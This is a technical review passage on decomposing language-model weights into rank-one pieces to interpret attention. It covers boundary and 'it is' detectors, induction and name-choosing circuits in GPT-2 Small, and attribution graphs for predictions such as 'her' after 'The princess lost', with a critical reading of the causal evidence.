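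To find out what information the heads might carry forward, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for value pieces that the model tends to need at the same tokens as k:119. They list 17, which have more specific triggers than k:119, according to the automatic labels in the online version of their paper. For example, v:531 is for opening brackets and quotation marks, v:612 for closing ones, v:299 for commas and semicolons, and v:919 for line breaks and indentation. This suggests that k:119 marks a token as a boundary and the value pieces record what kind of boundary it is. However, the fact that the model needs two pieces at the same token doesn't prove that the attention from one moves the information from the other, and some of the automatic labels are known to be wrong.

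The heads may also carry some of the same information. Using data where k:119 matters, Bushnaq and colleagues list the five value pieces for each head whose read directions have the largest effect through that head's W_OV matrix. Two pieces are on all six lists: v:984, labelled as firing on punctuation and symbols, and v:346, labelled as distinguishing function words from content words. But the ranking doesn't correct for size, so a large piece could rank near the top for every head. On this data, the overall overlap in what the heads read is not high, while the overlap in what they write is somewhat above chance.

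Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the last boundary helps a language model close brackets, continue a bulleted list and recognise when a token is inside a quotation. They say that confirming this would require knowing how later layers use the information. They find q:316, k:329 and k:119 among the pieces involved in closing an angle bracket, but they have no similar evidence for the other uses.

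### "It is" and "there is"

The last behaviour is more selective and involves q:308, the query piece from the previous section that responds to most linking verbs but usually matters only when a matching key comes before the verb. The interaction strengths suggest that its main matches are the key pieces k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most to "there" and less to "here" and "it".

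These interactions are much less spread out across heads than the previous two. They are strongest in L1H3 and weaker in L1H5, and q:308 has negligible weight in the other four heads. So although the pieces can span all six heads, the decomposition also finds behaviours that are mostly in one.

Bushnaq and colleagues first thought of the pairs in grammatical terms. In "It is unusual", the word "it" refers to nothing in particular, a use linguists call "expletive". In "It is mine", the word refers to an object. The model tends to depend on k:218 more for expletive uses, but it depends on the piece for both uses, and not for "he is" or "they are". The pair of q:308 and k:218 is therefore better described as detecting "it" followed by a linking verb.

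The detector is not very accurate. A linking verb late in a text often interacts strongly with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The formula helps explain these errors. A pair's contribution depends on how strongly each piece responds to its own token and on the distance between the tokens, but the formula has no factor for whether "it" is the verb's subject. If the static strength falls off slowly with distance, an unrelated "it" can score nearly as high as the right one. Earlier computation could prevent this by marking which verb goes with which subject, but only one layer comes before this one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether layer 1 is too early for a better detector or the model is too small to have one.

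The pair of q:308 and k:485 works similarly. It directs attention to "there" in "There is" and "here" in "Here are", and also to expletive "it", though less strongly than the pair with k:218 does. In "make it probable", only the pair with k:218 picks out "it". The two key pieces also tend to occur with the same value pieces, including v:180, labelled "fires on pronouns and dummy subjects (it, there)". One value piece, v:448, tends to occur only with k:485, and its label links it to "there", "where" and "here" before forms of "to be". Another shared value piece, v:649, is labelled as firing on the marker that ends a document. It's unclear how that relates to "it" or "there", so the label may be incomplete.

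Bushnaq and colleagues report no separate ablation for this behaviour. The causal importances provide some indirect support, because training fits them to the results of masking. By this measure, q:308 matters mainly where a suitable word comes before the verb, and k:485 tends to matter where a linking verb comes after the word. We would expect this if each piece worked only through the other. But the importances are another network's estimates, and they don't show how the pair changes attention. Removing q:308 had no distinguishable effect on attention averaged over ordinary text. A fairer test would measure L1H3's attention only at linking verbs that follow "it" or "there", with and without each key piece.

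It is also unclear what the model does with the information. A verb after "there" tends to introduce something new, so recognising such phrases would help the model predict what follows. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the effect on later layers to future work. They also haven't studied how pieces combine across attention layers, and say they have "barely scratched the surface" of attention in this model. The three behaviours involve four of the 720 live pairs in one of the four layers. Nearly all attention in that layer seems to involve q:316 or k:329, so the four pairs may account for a larger share of it than four in 720, but nobody has reported how much.

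### Comparison with pairs of features

Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD gives a satisfying decomposition of attention across several heads, "perhaps for the first time". One earlier method to compare it with comes from the AI company Anthropic. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also split attention scores into a sum over pairs, but they split the activations instead of the weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and wrote the vector at each position as a sum of learned features, plus a bias and an error. The main part of a head's score is then

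Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W_QKʰfⱼ),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are feature directions, aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths at the later and earlier positions, and W_QKʰ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms involve the bias and the error. Kamath and colleagues note that others had used the same idea before, in less depth.

Kamath and colleagues use nearly the same algebra as VPD. In both methods, each head has its own sum of terms, and a term is large when something at the later token matches something at the earlier one. The methods differ in the middle factor, the head's weights, which Kamath and colleagues leave whole. Their method can therefore identify which features a head matches, but not which part of the weights does the matching. VPD also splits the weights, into pieces that can span several heads and be removed from all of them together.

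Kamath and colleagues did study behaviour that involves many heads. For each connection between two features, they calculated every head's contribution:

aₛ aₜ (fₜ · W_OVʰfₛ) × (the head's attention from the later position to the earlier one),

where s is the feature at the earlier position and t is the one it influences at the later position. They call these contributions "head loadings". This shows how much each head contributes to a connection, but the result is a list of heads rather than one unit that spans them. Bushnaq and colleagues are therefore right that the earlier work did not divide attention layers into functional units that can span heads. Whether such units are an advantage depends partly on whether they reflect how the model works or the way VPD merges pieces with the same read direction.

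VPD also deals with the distance between tokens more directly than the method of Kamath and colleagues, which they describe for attention without rotary embedding. They say it can be extended, but they leave out the effect of position in one of their main examples. In the 67-million-parameter model, distance is central to the previous-token pair, and the static interaction strength shows it explicitly.

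The feature method has stronger causal evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced these answers to two sets of heads. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and the other when they don't. In the question about yellow, they then changed only what these heads received at the colour word, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the first set and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No". This links a particular interaction to a change in attention, and that change to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues showed the first link for previous-token attention, and neither link for the other two behaviours.

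Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows why the output matters. To stop the model from repeating a name that appeared earlier in the text, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, heads in later layers start attending to it instead. Later layers of the 67-million-parameter model might compensate in the same way for the loss of q:316, which measuring attention only in layer 1 would not reveal.

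Neither method fully explains attention. Both split the score, but the attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, and say that finding the interactions that keep attention away from other tokens still takes manual inspection. Their autoencoders also leave errors, which in one example hid how the model arrived at the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. VPD's pieces, including the remainder, add up to the original weights, so the full sum has no such error, but researchers interpret only the live pairs, which are part of that sum.

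VPD's units are new compared with this earlier work, but "satisfying" is too strong when only one of the three behaviours has had a direct causal test. "First" is also hard to judge from this comparison, because Kamath and colleagues' method is one of five earlier attempts that Bushnaq and colleagues cite as falling short. Neither group has applied both methods to the same model, which would show whether the feature pairs and the weight pieces pick out the same interactions.

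## Were induction and other known circuits recovered?

Attention to the previous token is the first half of induction, probably the best-known circuit in language models. A circuit is a set of parts that carry out one computation together. Researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand, so we can test a decomposition by checking whether its pieces include the parts they found.

### How induction works

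Induction lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Petra" and the latest word is "Aunt", the model can predict "Petra", even if the two words never appeared together in its training data. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the mechanism in detail in 2022. In the standard account, it takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. At "Petra", the first head attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Aunt".
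2. At the second "Aunt", the second head's query matches the key at "Petra", because the record there agrees with the current token.
3. The second head copies the identity of "Petra" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

The second head is called the induction head. Its keys depend on what the first head wrote, so the circuit needs at least two attention layers.

This account is a simplification. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, later tested it in a small attention-only model using causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The simple account explained only part of what the induction heads contributed, so a correct decomposition of a real model might be more complicated than these three steps.

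### A toy model with one marker

The clearest recovery of induction is in a toy model. Christensen and Smith trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. Its input was a sequence of random tokens with a special marker inserted twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. They used only this final prediction to train and decompose the model.

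SPD found the following pieces, with the layers numbered from 0:

| Matrix | Where the model needs its pieces | Average number needed there | Different pieces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 0 | m | 1.0 | 1 |
| Key, layer 0 | s₁ | 1.0 | 1 |
| Value, layer 0 | s₁ | 1.0 | 1 |
| Query, layer 1 | s₂ | 1.0 | 1 |
| Key, layer 1 | m | 1.0 | 1 |
| Value, layer 1 | m | 5.1 | 11 |

This is the expected circuit, in which the first head carries information from s₁ to m and the second carries the identity of m to s₂. The one exception is the layer 0 key piece, which also counts as needed at about 18 percent of the unrelated random tokens. Christensen and Smith also approximated the matrices with singular value decomposition, which needed more pieces than SPD to match the model's output.

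The value matrix in layer 1 needs more pieces because it has to pass on which token m was. A rank-one piece transmits only one number, which Christensen and Smith believe is too little to separate 128 possible tokens clearly. There are 462 ways to choose five pieces out of eleven, so the tokens could share pieces instead of having one each, but nobody has checked whether the model uses such a code.

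To test the first head, Christensen and Smith left the position signal out of m's query but kept it in the key at s₁. Attention from m to s₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.094. The head therefore relies on m's position, as expected for previous-token attention.

The decomposed model's attention patterns match the original's less well than its outputs do. The KL divergence between the attention patterns is 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. One possible reason is that the first head's attention affects the answer only at m, so training did not constrain it elsewhere. But the second head's attention affects the answer only at s₂, and it matches the original almost exactly. The explanation therefore requires the original second head to attend about evenly to every visible token at other positions, as it does without its query piece.

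The output error is only about 0.0001 with all the unneeded pieces switched off, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The network that predicts causal importance takes in the whole sequence and leaves the layer 1 key piece on only at m. The mask therefore marks the token that the second head has to find, so a decomposition could achieve a low error without reproducing the first head's work. Training with random masks discourages such shortcuts, but the errors reported with this result were all measured with causal-importance masking. Christensen and Smith caution that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even in toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

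### Why real text is harder

The toy task is also much easier than induction in ordinary text, because the marker is apparently the same token every time. One query piece and one key piece are enough to find the token that followed it.

They would not be enough for a whole vocabulary. As the formula in the previous section shows, a pair of pieces adds to the attention score the product of a number set by the current token, a number set by the earlier token, and a constant. Suppose the constant is positive. If the current token's number is positive, the pair adds most to the score of the earlier token with the largest number, whichever word is current. If the current token's number is negative, the pair adds most to the score of the earlier token with the smallest number. A single pair can therefore match at most two different words with their successors.

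A language model has to match each of thousands of words, such as "Aunt" or "Uncle", with what followed it earlier in the text, which takes many pairs working together. We can't tell from the toy result whether SPD would find all these pairs in a larger model, or whether a researcher would recognise them as parts of one mechanism. Training the same toy model with a few dozen different markers would be a harder test.

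### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues don't present an induction circuit in the main text of their paper. They do describe a possible first step, the pair of pieces in layer 1 that directs attention to the previous token. Layers 2 and 3 could contain the second step, but the researchers mainly studied attention in layer 1 and didn't trace the copied information into later keys.

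Its closest example to induction is the circuit for closing an angle bracket. In the text "< u , v", attention in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to "v", which appears to help trigger a query in layer 2 that matches keys at opening brackets. The two attention layers work partly in series, as they do in induction, but the first layer's output reaches the second layer's queries rather than its keys, as induction requires. The evidence for this link between layers comes from gradients on a single prompt.

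The procedure for grouping pieces works on one position at a time, so it is unlikely to reveal induction either. Bushnaq and colleagues give the query and key pieces of an induction head as an example of what it can miss. In the toy model, it would tend to group the first head's query piece with the second head's key and value pieces, since the model needs all of them at m. It would leave out the second head's query piece, which the model needs only at s₂.

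A simple, direct test would be to give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens can't be predicted from grammar or meaning, so a much lower loss on the copy would show that the model performs something like induction. Removing the pieces that matter only in the copy would then show whether the lower loss depends on them. Bushnaq and colleagues already used random tokens to measure attention to the previous token. Without the induction test, we can't tell whether VPD failed to isolate the circuit or this small model has little or no such circuit.

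### Pieces tied to activations

Cao and colleagues report finding parts of an induction circuit in GPT-2 Small, a model trained on real text. They used their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

For a matrix with input x and output y, ASPD looks for rank-one pieces such that

y ≈ Σ꜀ s꜀ (v꜀·x) u꜀,

where s꜀ is 1 if piece c is on and 0 if it is off. The switches come from a learned encoder, which reads the residual stream and turns each vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Number c has two uses. It is the strength of feature c, one of the learned directions that make up the residual vector, and it also turns on piece c whenever it is above zero.

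Training jointly reduces the error in rebuilding the matrix's output from the pieces and the error in rebuilding the residual vector from the features. Each piece is therefore tied to one feature, and the texts that activate the feature show when the piece is on.

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would have removed each piece and measured its effect on every feature, or the reverse, and then trained the method to keep these effects few. With 6,144 pieces and as many features per matrix, that would mean testing about 38 million combinations at every training step. They instead share one number between a feature and a piece, which takes less computation.

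In the odd-one-out test, the judge was right 68 percent of the time for ASPD's pieces in GPT-2 Small, 62 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 57 percent in Qwen-3-8B, all well above VPD's scores. But ASPD's switches are features of the activations, which are often readable, so the good scores are partly due to the design. They show that people can tell when a piece is on, but they don't show that the piece corresponds to a separate part of the weights.

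Cao and colleagues looked for a known circuit only in GPT-2 Small, the one model they decomposed throughout. They also decomposed an attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and isn't small by the standards of this research, but decomposing a single matrix can't reveal a circuit that runs through several layers.

### Choosing between Mary and John

The chosen circuit completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads mainly responsible. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group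 copies the remaining name. Detecting the repetition partly depends on induction.

Cao and colleagues examined one head of each main type. The table gives their labels for each head's most important query and key pieces. Heads are numbered by layer, then by position within the layer.

| Head | Known role | Attention studied | Query pieces | Key pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attend to the previous token | "went" to the first "John" | Follows a name; two general pieces | Names; two general pieces |
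| 3.0 | Detect a repeated token | Second "John" to the first | "John" | "John" |
| 5.5 | Induction | Second "John" to "went" | Names | Token following a name |
| 8.6 | Suppress the repeated name | "to" to the second "John" | Prepositions | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones |
| 9.6 | Copy the remaining name | "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and some verbs; contexts around a certain name | Names |
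| 11.10 | Lower the score of the remaining name | "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs | Names |

For each head, they ranked pairs of pieces by how much each pair added to the attention score. They then subtracted the top-ranked pieces from the query and key matrices and recalculated the attention. The relevant attention changed in all six heads, and in head 5.5 the induction pattern disappeared.

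They also traced connections between the heads. An output piece for head 3.0 and another for head 5.5 were among the strongest influences on the value pieces of head 8.6. Output pieces of head 8.6 in turn influenced the queries of heads 9.6 and 11.10. Information passes through Wang and colleagues' circuit in the same order. The estimates leave out a normalisation step between layers, which rescales the residual stream before it reaches the next head.

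### How complete is the match?

The result for head 5.5 doesn't fully explain induction. In the example sentence, "and" follows "Mary" and "went" follows "John", so induction requires a second "John" to attend to "went" and a second "Mary" to attend to "and". The main query piece responds to names in general, and the main key piece responds to tokens that follow names in general. By the argument about products above, this pair favours the same position whichever name is current, unless its response to one of the names is negative. Other pairs must therefore usually match particular names. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no piece for "the token after John", and suggest that using more pieces per matrix might reveal one.

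The connection from the previous-token head is also incomplete. In the standard account, its output reaches the induction head's keys, but the strong connection that Cao and colleagues report goes from head 4.11 to a value piece of head 5.5. The corresponding key piece is on at the same tokens because query, key and value pieces with the same number share a switch, so this doesn't show that the key piece reads head 4.11's output.

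As a separate check on head 5.5, they gave the model four sequences, each consisting of 60 random tokens followed by the same 60 in the same order. They scored each output piece by how much more active it was in the second copy than in the first. The piece they had identified ranked in the top five among those that take at least a quarter of their read direction from this head. But a piece that only detects repeated tokens would also score well, since every token in the second copy is a repeat. Their test for duplicates shuffles the second copy, so comparing each piece's scores on the two tests would help distinguish induction from duplicate detection.

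The account of name copying has a similar gap. In head 9.6, the value piece with the greatest estimated effect responds to "Mary" as a female name. It supports an output piece that predicts female names, and it suppresses one that predicts male names. This is enough to choose between Mary and John, but it wouldn't be enough to choose between Mary and Alice. Cao and colleagues looked for a piece specific to Mary and didn't find one.

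The match is also limited as evidence because the researchers knew from Wang and colleagues which heads and positions to examine, and had 6,144 candidate pieces to choose from in each matrix. The analysis therefore tests whether ASPD can describe a known circuit, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. It also centres on one prompt, and they say they did not try the variant with three different names.

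The removals are the strongest evidence, but Cao and colleagues report how these changed attention, not whether GPT-2 Small stopped answering "Mary". ASPD's pieces also don't have to add up to the original weights, so subtracting one could add a new disturbance to the matrix as well as remove something the model uses. Removing random pieces of similar size from the same heads would show how much of the change is specific to the chosen pairs.

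The table compares the evidence for each mechanism across the models.

| Known mechanism | Model | Recovered? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with one marker | Two-layer toy model | Yes, though attention in the first layer matches poorly | Pieces needed at the expected tokens; attention lost without the position signal |
| Previous-token attention | 67-million-parameter model | Yes | Removing a piece, or one pair's contribution, greatly reduces the attention |
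| Full induction circuit | 67-million-parameter model | Not shown in the main text | No direct test there |
| Previous-token attention, duplicate detection and suppression of the repeated name | GPT-2 Small | Largely, on one prompt | Removing pieces changes attention; further probes for the last two |
| Induction in head 5.5 | GPT-2 Small | In part; no piece found for matching a particular name | Removing a pair eliminates the pattern; a probe that duplicate detectors could also pass |
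| Copying the remaining name | GPT-2 Small | In part; the pieces distinguish gender, not the particular name | Gradient estimates; removing pieces shifts attention |
| Indirect object identification | Qwen-3-8B | Not attempted | Only one matrix decomposed |

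## How does the model predict one particular token?

A decomposition can be checked against known circuits only where someone has already found the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues also took single predictions of their 67-million-parameter model, such as "her" after "The princess lost", and traced each one back through the pieces to the words of the prompt. The number of pieces involved depends heavily on the test. For "her", they counted 150 pieces with adversarial masks and 6 without.

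### Attributions

An attribution estimates how much one piece, the source, adds to the activation of a later piece, the target. The obvious starting point is the gradient, the rate at which the target's activation changes as the source's does. But every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a piece in layer 0 can act on a piece in layer 3 directly and also by way of pieces in between. Bushnaq and colleagues want only the direct effect, so they block the gradient at every other piece. The attribution is then

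attribution = (blocked gradient) × aₛ × gₛ,

where aₛ is the source's activation and gₛ is its causal importance. A source that the model doesn't need gets an attribution of zero, however active it is.

Suppose piece A has an activation of 0.5, piece B's activation is twice A's, and piece C's is three times A's plus four times B's. A small change in A affects C both directly and through B, and the ordinary gradient adds the two effects: 3 + 4 × 2 = 11. With the route through B blocked, the gradient is 3. If the model needs both A and B, A's attribution to C is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and B's is 4 × 1 = 4. These add up to 5.5, C's whole activation. An attribution graph shows these attributions as arrows, from the words of the prompt through the pieces to the predicted token. Most arrows stay at one position in the text. Only arrows from key and value pieces to attention output pieces can run from an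 earlier position to a later one.

The attributions add up because everything in the example is linear. In the model, an arrow may pass through MLP neurons or the attention softmax, which are nonlinear, so a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and a single key piece puts the first token's score 7 above the second's. The first token then gets 99.9 percent of the attention. A gradient estimate puts the piece's contribution at 0.6 percentage points, but removing the piece would cut the first token's share to 50 percent.

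Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They add that nobody could compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph records how strongly pieces influenced each other on one prompt but omits the rule that connects them. In several places they also removed pieces from the model and measured the effect, which is better evidence than the graph's arrows.

### Pruning for one prediction

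At the average of 205 pieces per position, the three words "The princess lost" would need about 600. Many of these have little to do with "her". They help with the predictions after "The" and "princess", or with other tokens that could follow "lost". To find the pieces that matter for "her", Bushnaq and colleagues learned a new set of causal importances for this one prompt. The pieces themselves stay fixed. The new scores start from the old ones, only pieces that already scored above zero can take part, and training lowers

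L = −ln p("her") + λ Σ g^0.3,

where p("her") is the probability of "her" after "lost" in a masked run, the sum covers every piece at every position, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pieces whose scores stay above zero form the graph. A piece that survives at two positions appears in it twice.

They pruned in two ways. For the robust graphs, half of the first term came from runs with random masks and half from runs with adversarial masks found with four steps of gradient ascent. For the small graphs, they used only causal-importance masking, which turned off every piece with a score of zero.

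Sharing mask choices across a batch usually keeps the adversarial search from exploiting noise, but this doesn't work with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the search choose masks only for the pieces that already counted as needed on the prompt, and drew the other masks at random.

The formula also rewards giving "her" a higher probability than the model does. The model gives it 0.586, but the loss keeps falling as the probability rises from there towards 1. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative that matches the model's full distribution at the chosen position, but they optimise the graphs in their case studies for a single token.

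### "The princess lost her crown"

The table gives the probability of "her" after "lost" when the model runs on each graph. The original model's figure is 0.586.

| Graph | Pieces | Causal-importance masking | Random masking | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Small | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

In the robust graph, the two largest positive attributions to "her" come from two separate pathways. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost":

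1. At "princess", the pieces 0.mlp.up:327 and 0.mlp.down:3473 respond to the word. The second is the polysemantic piece from an earlier section that fires on text about women, among other things.
2. In layer 3, the value piece 3.attn.v:676 picks up this signal at "princess".
3. Attention moves it to "lost". The key piece involved, 3.attn.k:145, matters on almost every token, and so does the query, so this seems to be ordinary previous-token attention.
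4. At "lost", the output piece 3.attn.o:281 writes the result into the residual stream and raises the score of "her".

When Bushnaq and colleagues removed 3.attn.o:281 from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his". This was still the right kind of pronoun but had the wrong gender, which is good evidence that the piece carries information about gender.

The other pathway starts from the verb "lost". Several pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to it and feed 2.mlp.up:401, the verb piece described earlier, which feeds 2.mlp.down:773. That last piece directly raises the score of "her". Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pathway as favouring object pronouns after a verb. But "her" is possessive in this sentence, and much the same pathway appears when the model predicts "his", which isn't an object pronoun. "Pronouns that can follow a verb" may be a more accurate description. Bushnaq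 and colleagues don't report removing this pathway, so the arrows are the only evidence for it.

The small graph consists of six pieces from these same two pathways: four that carry gender and two that respond to the verb. It looks like a short, complete explanation. It was not fitted to the sentence with "lady" in place of "princess", but the same six pieces at the same positions still give "her" a probability of 0.895 there under causal-importance masking. Under random masking, the probability is only 0.275.

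### Why six pieces are not a full account

The six pieces are sufficient in the sense that the model predicts "her" when they are on and all the others are off. The adversarial result shows that the model may not predict "her" when the six are on and only some of the others are off. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the only possible tokens are "her" and "his", and let s be the score of "her" minus the score of "his", so that p("her") = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Six pieces together add 3 to s. Twenty others add 0.5 each, and another twenty subtract 0.5 each.

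| Pieces left on | s | p("her") |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 3 | 95% |
| The six | 3 | 95% |
| The six and the twenty that subtract | −7 | 0.1% |
| The six and the twenty that add | 13 | over 99.99% |

As in the earlier examples of cancelling pieces, random masks would rarely expose the problem, but an adversarial search will find the case in the third row. The only way to prevent this is to count the twenty helpful pieces as needed and include them in the graph. The worst case the search can then find is the one with all the opposing pieces left on, which is the original model.

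The real figures fit this pattern. The 150-piece graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 on its own, and its worst case of 0.443 is not far below the model's 0.586. So most of the 150 pieces probably favour "her" or suppress other tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the small graph's failure similarly, saying that its six pieces don't suppress the other pathways, which would lead to different tokens.

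This also means that the robust graph doesn't fully account for the prediction. The model gives 41 percent of the probability to tokens other than "her". Training only has to keep "her" likely, so the graph can leave out pieces that support the other tokens. Even after a search of only four steps, 0.443 is lower than 0.586, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the graph is also missing some of the relevant computation.

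The small graph also lacks query and key pieces, so its heads spread their attention evenly, as Christensen and Smith noted for GPT-2 Small. Only three positions are visible here, so "lost" still receives a third of what it would get by attending to "princess" alone, and that is apparently enough. The original model moves this information through previous-token attention. The graph's six pieces produce the right word partly by replacing that step with an average, which would contain much less of "princess" in a longer sentence.

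Pruning with random masks didn't solve the problem. It left 14 pieces on the same prompt, and adversarial masking again brought "her" below 0.0005.

However, part of the difference between 150 and 6 comes from the penalty λ, which Bushnaq and colleagues report was 0.09 for the robust graph and 1.0 for the small one. A penalty eleven times as strong will make a graph smaller whichever masks are used. The bracket example below is a fairer comparison because its penalties are closer, at 0.05 and 0.1, and one graph is still more than ten times the size of the other.

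### The prince

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The robust graph has 160 pieces and gives "his" a probability of 1.000 under causal-importance masking, 0.998 under random masking and 0.383 under adversarial masking. It shares 95 pieces, at the same positions, with the 150-piece princess graph. The shared pieces include the verb pathway but not the pieces that carry femaleness.

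This is roughly what one would hope for from two sentences that differ in one noun and its pronoun, but the small graphs don't behave this way. The small graphs for "princess" and "prince" have six pieces each and share none of them. The gender pieces ought to differ, but the two verb pieces differ as well. For "princess" they are in the layer 2 MLP, and for "prince" they are 0.mlp.up:3063 and 0.mlp.down:1189, in layer 0. All four verb pieces are in the robust graph for "princess", and Bushnaq and colleagues report the same verb pathway in the one for "prince", so the small graphs alone could wrongly suggest that the model handles the verb "lost" differently in the two sentences. Each small graph contains just enough of that pathway to produce the answer, and which part it contains seems to be partly accidental.

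The other four pieces in the small prince graph run from the layer 0 MLP through layer 3 attention, like the femaleness pathway, but they are less specific. They fire in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model may predict male pronouns by default, unless something marks the subject as female. As support, they ran the princess prompt on the six pieces from the prince graph, and the model predicted "his".

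That test gives only limited support for a default, because pruning had selected those six pieces for producing "his" and the run left out every piece that carries femaleness. "His" was the likely result with or without a default. Removing 3.attn.o:281 gives better support, because it changed the prediction from "her" to "his" with the rest of the model intact. But "princess" may contribute to "his" in other ways, for example as a word that tends to appear near "prince". More direct tests would be to use a prompt with a neutral noun, such as "The visitor lost", or to remove the less specific pieces from the whole model and check whether it still predicts "his" on the prince prompt.

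### Closing an angle bracket

The second case study uses the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The robust graph has 158 pieces and the small one has 14. Bushnaq and colleagues say that most of the 158 seem to specialise in closing brackets and other delimiters. They find this surprisingly many for a model with about 10,000 live pieces, and suggest that closing a delimiter may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well.

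The two pieces with the largest attributions to ">" are both in MLP down matrices, one in layer 3 and one in layer 2. They removed these from the original model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| 3.mlp.down:1414 | 0.158 |
| 2.mlp.down:1560 | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The lost probability goes to other marks, such as ")" and ")$". Without these pieces, the model still predicts a closing delimiter, but no longer favours the angle bracket.

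The attributions suggest that the layer 2 piece affects the output partly through the layer 3 MLP and partly directly. Removing the pieces provides a rough check. Removing the layer 3 piece divides the odds of ">" (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by 6.4, and removing the layer 2 piece divides them by 3.8. Removing both divides the odds by 25, which is about what we would expect if the two pieces contributed separately to the score of ">", since 6.4 × 3.8 is 24. If the layer 2 piece worked mainly by feeding the layer 3 piece, removing both would lower the odds little more than removing the layer 3 piece alone.

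Both pieces need information about the opening bracket, three tokens back, to favour ">". Attention carries this information forward, and each layer has a different role.

**Layer 1.** The query at "v" is q:316, the piece behind previous-token attention. It interacts with two key pieces at "<", k:329 and k:119, so the bracket receives attention partly because it is recent and partly because it is a syntax boundary. Five output pieces then write to "v", including o:899, which is active while an angle bracket is open, and o:187, which is active in markup and other code. Removing the layer 1 output pieces at "v" from the original model cuts the probability of ">" to 0.015. But the model's top prediction is then the marker that ends a document, with a probability of only 0.056, so the removal seems to have damaged its predictions in general, and the low probability of ">" doesn't show how much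 of the damage is specific to brackets.

Layer 2 has two query pieces at "v" and four key pieces at "<", at least two of which fire on opening brackets and similar marks. One of the queries, q:279, gets a high attribution from the markup piece o:187 in layer 1 and a smaller one from the open-bracket piece o:899. These attributions are the evidence for the link between layers mentioned in the previous section. Bushnaq and colleagues say that bracket information from layer 1 partly triggers this query. The markup piece's attribution is larger, so the main signal may be the more general one that the text is markup or code.

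Nine value pieces at "<" supply the information that attention retrieves. The group's clustering procedure places two of them in a component that also includes a layer 1 value piece and responds to opening angle brackets. Fourteen output pieces write the result to "v". Removing the layer 2 output pieces lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02, but raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The clearest result in the case study is therefore that layer 2 attention gives the later layers information about which kind of bracket is open.

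Layer 3 attends to "<" and "u" through generic previous-token attention and matters much less. Removing its output pieces lowers the probability of ">" only to 0.498, as long as 3.attn.o:806, which probably sets the typical size of the activations, stays in place. The layer's small role is specific to brackets, since the same layer carries gender in the princess sentence.

None of the queries in the graph seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues predicted that the model might also close the bracket after "u". The model's top prediction there is indeed ">", with a probability of 0.119. The graph for that prediction has 162 pieces and a similar structure. This result gives the explanation some support, but the explanation doesn't account for why the probability is so much lower than after "v". The researchers suspect that the longer text makes a mathematical context more obvious.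 After the comma, the model doesn't predict a closing bracket.

The pathway described in the 14-piece graph is much simpler. It runs from "<" through the layer 0 MLP to one value piece and two output pieces in layer 2 attention, then to the MLPs of layers 2 and 3. It doesn't pass through layer 1 attention, although the original model does very badly without that layer's output at "v".

Causal-importance masking can hide this dependence even in the 158-piece graph. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 output pieces from that graph and ran it with two kinds of masking. With adversarial masks, the probability of ">" fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. With causal-importance masking, it stayed at about 1.000, so anyone relying on that test would have concluded that layer 1 attention plays no part.

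### Have earlier studies counted too few parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem extends beyond their own model to a large fraction of the work on finding circuits. Researchers have often looked for circuits by removing parts of a network, or by learning a mask that switches parts off, and keeping whatever is enough for the task. If they never try other combinations of the removed parts, their circuits may have the same problem as the six-piece graph. Training a mask only with the unneeded parts fully off doesn't show that those parts are also harmless at half strength.

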